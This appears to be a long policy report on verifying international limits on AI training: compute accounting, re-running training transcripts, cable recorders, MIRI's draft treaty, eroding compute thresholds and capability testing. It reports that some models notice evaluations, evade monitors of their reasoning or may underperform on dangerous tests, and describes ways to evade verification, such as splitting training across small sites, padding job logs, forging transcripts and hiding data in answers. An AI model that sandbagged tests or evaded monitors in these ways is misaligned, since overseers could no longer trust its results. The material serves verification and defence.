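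Inspectors could also make training harder by limiting the speed of connections between chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI researchers, notes that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. Operators could therefore use slow cables between chips meant only for inference. Scher and Thiergart imagine groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. To prevent training, the limits might have to be so strict that they also block permitted work with images and video, which needs more bandwidth than text.

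If none of this gives enough confidence, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort because a site's operator can cut the power from one place. A shutdown would also stop all the useful work the chips were doing.

### Training spread over many sites

Sensors can't detect training at sites that don't have them, and a treaty needs a size below which clusters don't have to be registered or monitored. The MIRI draft sets this limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s. A developer could try to stay under it by dividing a run among many small sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before sharing its results, so the sites would exchange far less data than the chips in an ordinary cluster do.

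In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated this with sites just under the limit, ordinary internet connections and up to two years of training. Enough hardware to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's cap, would cost $1.6 million. The hardware would cost $31 million to pass 10²⁵ FLOP and $3.8 billion to pass 10²⁶.

The last figure corresponds to about 75,000 H100s at 4,706 sites. In one data centre, at 40% of peak speed, the same chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 38 days. Rahman also estimates that the scattered run would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in one place with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Evasion is therefore cheap under a low cap but very expensive under a high one.

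The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of 10²⁶, so the figures for larger runs are extrapolations. Rahman considers the general finding robust and expects distributed training to improve.

*Beyond Training* (2026) makes the stronger claim that each small site's computing and network use can be indistinguishable from work that has nothing to do with AI. That may be true if the only evidence is the site's internet traffic or electricity bill. A sensor on the chips would probably still detect the training, because each site has to calculate updates to its own copy of the model, but nobody would have installed one at an undeclared site.

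Bandwidth limits look weaker against training spread across sites, because the sites Rahman describes need less than 100 megabits per second, thousands of times less than the connections in a modern data centre provide. Slow cables between groups of 128 chips would stop ordinary training but might not stop this kind. Rahman also doubts that capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic would help much, since the traffic is encrypted and could look like a household's.

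BIS's threshold for remote access, about 760 H100s, would not catch such a network either. It is 47 times the size of one of these sites, and BIS would count the sites together only if somebody showed that they were linked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a run among cloud providers to splitting bank transactions to avoid automatic reports. Banks can notice split transactions because they handle the money, but a company that owns its chips needs no provider who could notice a split run.

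MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a small change to the draft treaty that would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Evaders could no longer use older chips with modest speed but a lot of memory. MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report what they saw.

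Rahman also recommends a chip registry, which researchers proposed in 2023 as a way to catch smugglers. A registry is especially effective against training on scattered chips, because scattering them wastes much of their computing power. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP this way costs about three times as much as in a single cluster, so the developer would have to keep many more chips off the registry.

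## Checking a declared training run

Meters and registries help a verifier find training that nobody declared. When a developer does declare a run, the verifier has to check whether the declaration is true. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on 25,000 H100s with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier needs to confirm the reported FLOP and then show that the same chips didn't also train something else.

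### Accounting for chip time

An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. If the chips worked at 40% of full speed, the declared run took

9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (25,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 910,000 seconds,

or about 10.5 days. But the site's electricity meter shows that the chips were busy for 60 days. At the same rate they would have done about 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the cap, needs another explanation.

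The developer will probably say that the chips spent the other seven weeks answering customers' requests. The method for checking this claim is called compute accounting, a term Scher and Thiergart take from Baker and colleagues. The operator keeps a register of every job and the chip-hours it took (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). The verifier tests whether the register is accurate, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

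The 25,000 chips had 36 million chip-hours in 60 days, and a second run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the same speed would need about 7 million. The register could therefore leave 19% of the time unexplained and still rule out such a run. The margin shrinks quickly if the verifier wants to rule out smaller runs or has to cover a longer period:

| Hidden run to rule out | Chip-hours it needs | Most time the register can leave unexplained over 60 days | Over a year |
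| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7 million | 2% | 0.3% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | 19% | 3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | The site is too small to do it | 32% |

If the hidden run reached 60% of full speed, each of these margins would be a third smaller.

Someone hiding a training run would fill the gaps in the register with invented chatbot jobs. To hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 24% of the chip-hours outside the declared run would have to be false, and a verifier who tested a dozen randomly chosen blocks of chip time would have about a 95% chance of finding a false one. For a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would need about 125 tests for the same chance.

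Overstated job times are harder to catch than invented jobs. Suppose the developer really did every chatbot job, but each took only three-quarters of the time in the register. That would free 7.4 million chip-hours, enough for the hidden run, and every job the verifier tested would be genuine. The verifier would have to time the jobs too, but the operator could supply deliberately slow software for the test. A strict verifier might count only the hours that well-tuned software would need, but an honest company with inefficient software would then have many unexplained hours.

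### Repeating parts of the training

A verifier can test an entry in the register by redoing some of the work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, works out how this could apply to training runs. The method relies on hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the file or find a different file that matches it. A developer who hands over a hash has therefore committed to a file without revealing it.

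Shavit's scheme works like this:

1. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. It records a hash of each copy, and the developer keeps the copy itself.
2. The developer also keeps a transcript of the run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved along the way.
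3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes, and asks for the transcript that accounts for each one.
4. On a cluster that both sides trust, the developer loads a checkpoint and repeats the training up to the next one. The result should be very close to the recorded checkpoint. It won't be identical, because tiny differences in how chips round numbers build up.

The model has to be copied at random moments, since an operator who knew the schedule could load a fake model just beforehand. The verifier repeats only some segments of the run, because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original training.

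If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can work out the compute from it. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training a model with 150 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the declared figure.

Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, so 95% of chips would have at least one after a month. If a secret run used all 25,000 chips at the site, inspecting a single chip would probably expose it. If it used only 1,000, the inspector would need to check about 60 chips to have a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run.

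Shavit estimated that catching every run of about 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide within a month would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed, the number of inspectors needed would double, which is still modest for a treaty of this importance.

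Forged transcripts are a bigger problem than staffing. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the re-running test, which was originally designed to settle disputes over who owned a model. A treaty violator would be a more dangerous forger because it would have the true transcript to work from and might use more compute on the forgery than on the training.

Shavit suggests ways to make forgery harder. A developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. To prevent this, a treaty could require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. Developers could also commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't know which weights a forgery would have to match. Committing to data in advance works badly for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during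 the run.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) added a test that needs less computation. It checks whether a checkpoint fits its declared training data better than it fits other training data. The verifier then repeats the training segments that look suspicious, plus some random ones. The combined method caught every published attack on the earlier test, but a state could develop a new attack and keep it secret until it needed it.

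Keeping every checkpoint would also be expensive, since each may take up terabytes. *SciCheck* (2026) avoids this by having the developer hash a batch of checkpoints before a random draw selects which segments the verifier will repeat. The developer then keeps the checkpoints needed for those segments and deletes the rest.

The re-running itself looks practical. The sampling works as it does for missing chips, so repeating 300 of 10,000 segments would probably expose a transcript in which 1% were fake. This would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or about eight days on 1,000 trusted H100s.

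### Recording what enters and leaves

Shavit's scheme depends on the chipmaker's firmware, which a rival state would trust no more than it trusts Nvidia's keys. It also needs security features that many older chips lack. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting recording devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. These devices would work with any chip.

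The device hashes all the data passing through it and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier later picks some at random. For each, the operator has to take the original data to a secure facility and repeat the work that produced it. If the new output has the same hash, the operator did the work. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

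Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side controls. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre into two copies, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. The device also overwrites spare fields in the data packets and evens out the packets' timing, since an operator could hide messages in either. Some of those fields need random numbers, which the two sides generate jointly so that neither can choose them.

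The device shows that the data leaving the site came from declared jobs. The developer could still train a secret model inside, but would have trouble getting it out. The developer also couldn't safely use the secret model to answer customers, because the answers wouldn't match when the verifier re-ran the customers' requests on the declared model.

This would be much more useful for checking the seven weeks of chatbot work than for checking the training run. Training sends little data out of the building until somebody moves the finished model, and Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for chatbot traffic. They say additional taps on the cables between the chips could record the data used in the calculations, and they are preparing a separate paper on that.

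The largest known leak is in the chatbot's answers. Re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its answers exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator can use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, where all 25,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second and every answer is under the operator's control, the operator could leak 5 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three weeks. Software that reproduces answers exactly would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has already published software that does this.

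Cankaya and colleagues calculate that storing a year of outgoing data from a site with 100,000 chips would take at most 1,260 petabytes. The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

Nobody has built the device yet, though financial regulators use similar recorders to monitor trading. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Even if the device worked perfectly, inspectors would have to guard the building, because an operator could otherwise get data out through a hidden radio or the power lines.

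### A data centre that rivals build together

All these schemes need somewhere to repeat the work. The Oxford University report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states jointly build, maintain and guard a neutral data centre. Simple recording hardware in each ordinary data centre would hash the data. The operator would later reveal the data inside the neutral centre, where programs would check whether the computing had followed the treaty. Both sides would get the result, but neither would see the other's data.

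Harack and colleagues prefer simple recording hardware because nobody can check the whole structure of a cutting-edge chip without destroying it. A recorder doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make it together in an older factory. They think it could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. New security features in AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

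They also describe a version that uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips that seals off a program and its data from the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that this feature also lets outsiders verify which code is running in the sealed area. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a customer could use such an area to check fine-tuning by repeating blocks of the work, which have to be small because the sealed area has limited resources.

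In the Oxford scheme, both sides have to trust the neutral centre, along with the recorders or the chips' sealed areas. They would build that trust by inspecting the hardware together and then monitoring it continuously. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They don't estimate the cost of the recording hardware and say that it needs more research.

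The neutral centre would be a major target for spies, because one break-in could expose several countries' best models. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, proposes a design that doesn't need jointly trusted computers. The operator and the verifier each repeat the sampled job on their own trusted computers, then compare the results. To protect the operator's secrets, the design disconnects the verifier's computers from outside networks and wipes their memory. Both sides then rely on this isolation instead of a shared machine, and isolation is easier to inspect.

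### What the evidence gives away

The transcript of the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run contains what a developer most wants to keep secret, and anyone who copied it could skip the training. Scher and Thiergart warn that if states ever need such a treaty, this information might be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

Hashes help, but using them carelessly can reveal secrets. If the recording device hashed each token of a chatbot's answer separately, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an attacker with one specialised chip could work out passages of fewer than about seven tokens in a month. They recommend hashing longer stretches of text, which makes guessing infeasible.

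The re-running is harder to protect because the computer needs the real data. Human inspectors can remember what they see, but, as Lawfare points out, programmers can write code that retains only what the check requires, and all parties can inspect that code before it runs. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this by running jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. But they all wanted the demonstration to succeed, and it didn't have to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

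Secrecy also matters to the verifier, because developers who know exactly which tests they face can prepare forgeries that pass. Shavit would let verifiers keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, and the Oxford scheme also allows for secret tests. However, a secret test might secretly extract the operator's data. The safest arrangement would let each test return only a very short answer, such as pass or fail, although an honest developer who failed would have trouble finding out why.

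### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, relies much more on people in the building. Its aim is to stop AI development well short of systems that could destroy humanity, so its limits are far below the cap in the example:

| Training compute | What the draft requires |
| --- | --- |
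| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run would be nine times the limit. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, would also have been illegal. A technical body set up by the treaty could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

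The draft defines training to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best settings. Developers must count the operations they performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so they can't reduce the total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

The monitoring applies to any "covered chip cluster", which the draft defines as a set of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on jobs together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. MIRI chose the limit partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities and register them, with serial numbers where available.

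Before a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report all its training code and data and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would check that it used only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities.

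Article VII covers everything else the chips do by requiring continuous on-site verification of total chip use at covered clusters. Permitted methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, operators' declarations of their jobs, and re-runs of those jobs. If the technical body isn't satisfied, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

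The draft needs people on site because its limits are low. At 40% of full speed, the 25,000 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 17 minutes and 10²⁴ in 28 hours. If the register left more than about 0.3% of a year's chip time unexplained, a prohibited run might fit in the gap. Compute accounting could not plausibly be that precise, because an operator could easily exaggerate the length of its jobs. A treaty with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could rely much more on compute accounting.

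The draft is weakest at protecting developers' secrets. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, and the technical body must log access to sensitive data. But inspectors from a rival state would check the developer's training code against the approved list, and the technical body would share information about declared runs with the US and Chinese governments. Developers might accept this for runs that are smaller than frontier runs and use well-known techniques, the only large-scale training the draft normally allows. They would be much less likely to accept it in a treaty that let companies keep training frontier models with secret methods.

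MIRI's reliance on inspectors is typical. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared jobs.

### What export control could contribute

All these schemes assume secure buildings with a known number of chips in them, which export deals can provide. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, presents a draft of Cankaya's system. In the discussion of the post, its author agreed with a reader that chip tracking was a very important problem but left it outside the design.

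Cloud providers' rental records and G42's planned assurance framework could also help start a register of jobs, though a verifier would still need a way to test them.

No current deal gives a verifier what it would need to check the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run. The deals don't require buyers to keep training transcripts, hash their checkpoints or set aside computers for re-running jobs. Even BIS's January condition on trained models doesn't require records that would link a model to its chips.

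The necessary tools are also at an early stage. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned pilot that will compare a declared list of jobs with hardware readings while independent testers try to defeat the system. The pilot will start with two servers with a total of 16 H100s, one fewer than the minimum for a covered cluster under MIRI's draft.

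Governments could use chip sales to speed this up. Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, as Shavit notes, so it could probably ship exported AI chips with firmware that records snapshots. A simpler licence condition would require buyers to hash their job registers and training checkpoints as they go and keep the originals. BIS wouldn't need to see the contents unless a later agreement gave inspectors the right to check them.

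Someone has to record a hash of the training transcript at the time of the run, because nobody can create this evidence afterwards. If a developer produces a transcript in 2028 for a run that finished in 2026, and nobody recorded a hash at the time, the verifier can't rule out that the developer wrote the transcript in 2028. Shavit suggested in 2023 that responsible companies start publishing hashes of their training transcripts voluntarily, which would cost very little and wouldn't need a treaty.

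## Checking what a model can do and how it was made safe

Suppose the transcript passes every test, and the verifier accepts that the developer used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its 25,000 H100s, which is within the treaty's cap of 10²⁵. A few years ago, so little compute would also have been good evidence that the model was well behind the best ones. It is weaker evidence now, because Kaplan has disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, some of them at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

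Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). LessWrong user backslashN noted that these totals include reinforcement learning. The strongest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that "most" does not rule this out for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

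### What two years do to a threshold

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, because their algorithms and data improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Researchers infer such figures from finished models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines a trend in capability with data on how much compute each model took, then uses statistics to separate the effect of extra compute from that of better software.

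If the rate holds,

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6ᵗ

and after two years the divisor is 36. The table follows a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Its last column uses 760 H100s, the size at which BIS's control on remote access begins to apply.

| Time from now | Compute for the same capability | Training time on 10,000 H100s | Training time on 760 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
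| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | more than 9 months | more than 10 years |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 weeks | 21 months |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 days | 3½ months |

By December 2028, a developer could use just under 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. A treaty body would have to halve its compute threshold every four or five months to keep it at the same level of capability. If diplomats chose a threshold and then negotiated for two years, it would be 36 times too high by the time they signed the treaty.

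The last column is probably too alarming, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Somebody with 760 chips would then gain less from new methods than a frontier developer does. However, McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, so sixfold may be too low.

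### The case for keeping a threshold anyway

McCandlish wants to keep the threshold but lower it. Anthropic accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said that because the rules relied on 10²⁶ alone, they had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish also thinks regulators should look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

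A compute threshold used this way determines which developers inspectors examine, while other checks determine whether a model is acceptable. Compute works well for choosing whom to inspect because inspectors can estimate it during a training run, before there is a finished model to test, and without judging what the model is good at. Developers far below the threshold never have to admit inspectors. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

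David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would burden smaller developers and so favour rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were less than ten times above the threshold. The concern about costs remains, but it is a better argument for making the first check cheap than for exempting capable models from checks.

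Lowering the threshold has drawbacks that Sacks did not mention. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. A lower threshold also makes cheating cheaper. By Rahman's estimates, the hardware for a secret run scattered across small sites costs about 120 times less at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²⁶. Better algorithms therefore weaken a compute rule both by making the old threshold meaningless and by pushing the new one down to a level where evasion is affordable.

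### Scoring how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a yardstick that lies closer to capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which scores how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

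A perfect predictor has a loss of 0, and a model that typically gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other.) Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

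*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models on a set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This measure would be convenient for a verifier, who would need only the model as it stood after pretraining and a text that the developer had never seen, and would not have to guess which questions to ask. But loss misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower capability score, 137 against 149. Kaplan warns that a limit that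 covered only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring new safety problems.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside party could fix that fairly easily with a shared test set. They worry more about cheating. A developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data, which is the access developers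 least want to give.

### Testing the right model

According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's alternative is to combine tests of a finished model's capabilities with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much of the development work AI is doing. A treaty would also have to rely mostly on capability evaluations, which are of little use unless the verifier is sure which model is being tested, since a developer with something to hide could submit a weaker one.

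The hashes from the training transcript help here. The verifier can check the evidence in this order:

1. The last checkpoint in the transcript has a hash, which the developer recorded at the time.
2. The verifier loads the model into a computer that both sides trust, calculates the hash of the file, and confirms that it matches.
3. After release, the verifier picks customer requests at random and repeats them on the tested copy. The answers should agree.

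Without the third step, the company could test one model and sell access to another. Even honest companies would complicate this step, because they often serve a model in a more compact number format, which changes the hash, and keep training it after its first release. A treaty would have to specify how much change requires a new test. Otherwise a developer could reach a forbidden capability through a series of small updates, none of which looked like a new model.

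When a model is tested matters as much as which model is tested. Developers use new models internally before selling them, and during that time a model may be writing code on the company's own systems. Pachocki thinks developers should have shared norms for evaluating such models by the time anyone first uses them. A rule that required tests only before public release would not cover this period of internal use. Testing rules also don't help if the verifier doesn't know the model exists.

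### Finding out what it can really do

A model may have an ability that it doesn't show in response to a simple request. To draw it out, which they call elicitation, testers try different instructions, give the model tools, let it make many attempts, or train it a little further on similar tasks. To test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, they can ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this design and notes that some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without strong safeguards.

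The statistics of chip inspections show why a low score is hard to interpret. If a model fails 300 times out of 300, the tester can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. But a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would still fail all 300 attempts 74% of the time. Somebody who could make 5,000 attempts with that model and recognise a right answer would almost certainly get one.

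A chip inspector draws at random from a complete list of chips, but no list exists of all the ways to ask a model for help. A better instruction or a few days of extra training might raise a model's success rate from one in a thousand to one in two. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper from MIRI, therefore considers it infeasible at present to put an upper bound on what a model can do. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, argued that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that governance plans give them.

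A developer also has no reason to search hard for abilities that would block its own release. Somebody else has to do the elicitation, and they need skills that match those of the developer's engineers and permission to modify a copy of the model. Larsen and colleagues would let auditors run a training pass to bring out any abilities the company had deliberately hidden. This access is a lot to ask for, but without it a treaty test mostly measures how cooperative the developer was.

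### Models that notice the test

A model can also distort test results on its own. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to keep rising and the main current methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse.

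A model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task. The effect is the same as giving a data centre a week's notice of an inspection, except that nobody at the company needs to have planned it.

Verifiers have several partial solutions. They could build tests from real work, such as tasks that customers have already sent, so that the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. They could also compare its behaviour on obvious tests with its behaviour on ordinary requests and treat a large difference as a warning sign. Extra training can sometimes bring out an ability that a model holds back. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, though less so if models are learning to evade this monitoring.

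Scher concludes that test scores can show only that someone should investigate a developer, not whether it has broken the rules. A high score on a dangerous task is strong evidence that the model can do it, since it is hard to succeed by accident, so a treaty could make high scores trigger duties automatically. A low score should clear a model only together with other evidence, such as its training data, its compute and what it does after release.

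### Promises that somebody can check

Treaty rules on safety practices would have the opposite difficulty. The practices are easy to describe, but many descriptions are too vague for an inspector to check. Almost any conduct would satisfy a promise to "develop AI responsibly", for example. An inspector can check a commitment only if it specifies an action and who judges it, and if it produces a record that the inspector can compare with something the developer doesn't control.

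| Commitment | A checkable version | What would prove it | How a cheat might get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test models before release | Nobody uses a new model until an outside tester has reported on it | Hash of the tested model, test logs, time of the first request it answered | Call the new model an update |
| Write a safety case | Outside reviewers must find the argument sound before release | The full argument, the data behind it and the reviewers' verdict | Keep awkward data from the reviewers |
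| Slow down capability research | At most 20% of compute goes to improving capabilities | A log of every job, with random checks | Label the work as something else |
| Stop certain research | No experiments with listed methods | Code reviews, interviews, whistleblowers | Move the work to a small cluster nobody knows about |

Safety cases depend heavily on the reviewer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's written arguments about risk. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work and judged that it generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about how far AI was speeding up the company's research and decided that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that, in METR's view, included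 too few people and asked questions that were too coarse.

Reviewers who see only the public version would have less information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. Both versions can be accurate, but only the private one would show how close the company was to its own limit.

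That limit is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. In November the company declared that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true. Under a treaty, they would still cause an argument if the rule didn't specify who decides and whether forecasts count. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a limit on loss, which at least involves a number.

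### Limiting research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in detail how a company could prove that it had slowed down. The company would log each job's chip-hours, user, model and data, then classify the job by whether it improves capabilities. In their example, capability research falls from 66% to 20% of compute, and serving customers takes up 51%. Every two weeks, the company would publish these shares, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the "non-capabilities" category, picked at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would verify everything.

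If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute were really used for capability research, 30 random picks would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise from a project's description that it was disguised capability research.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic method isn't robust enough against a company under pressure to cheat. With further measures, they think they could keep the error to about 6%. For 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed for a year, a 6% error would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a serious problem if the treaty forbids any single run above 10²⁵ FLOP, but it hardly matters if the aim is to slow a company down, because the company has still moved most of its chips to other work.

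Bans on research are harder still to verify, because developing good ideas doesn't take many chips. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s make up one server, half the size at which even the strict MIRI draft would start registering clusters. Scher takes no position on which research to ban, but lists 28 ways to check compliance and rates some as much more promising than others.

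For secret projects, Scher puts most hope in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Paying whistleblowers might help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. There are also few people to watch, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to push the frontier. Scher guesses that a credibly enforced ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law.

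At companies that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated review. An AI would read all the code and report only findings that bear on the treaty, such as a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would never see the rest. Inspectors would have to make sure the review ran every time and nobody had tricked the reviewing AI. They could also have several employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned research was going on. These statements are easy to collect, but a determined cheat would collect false ones.

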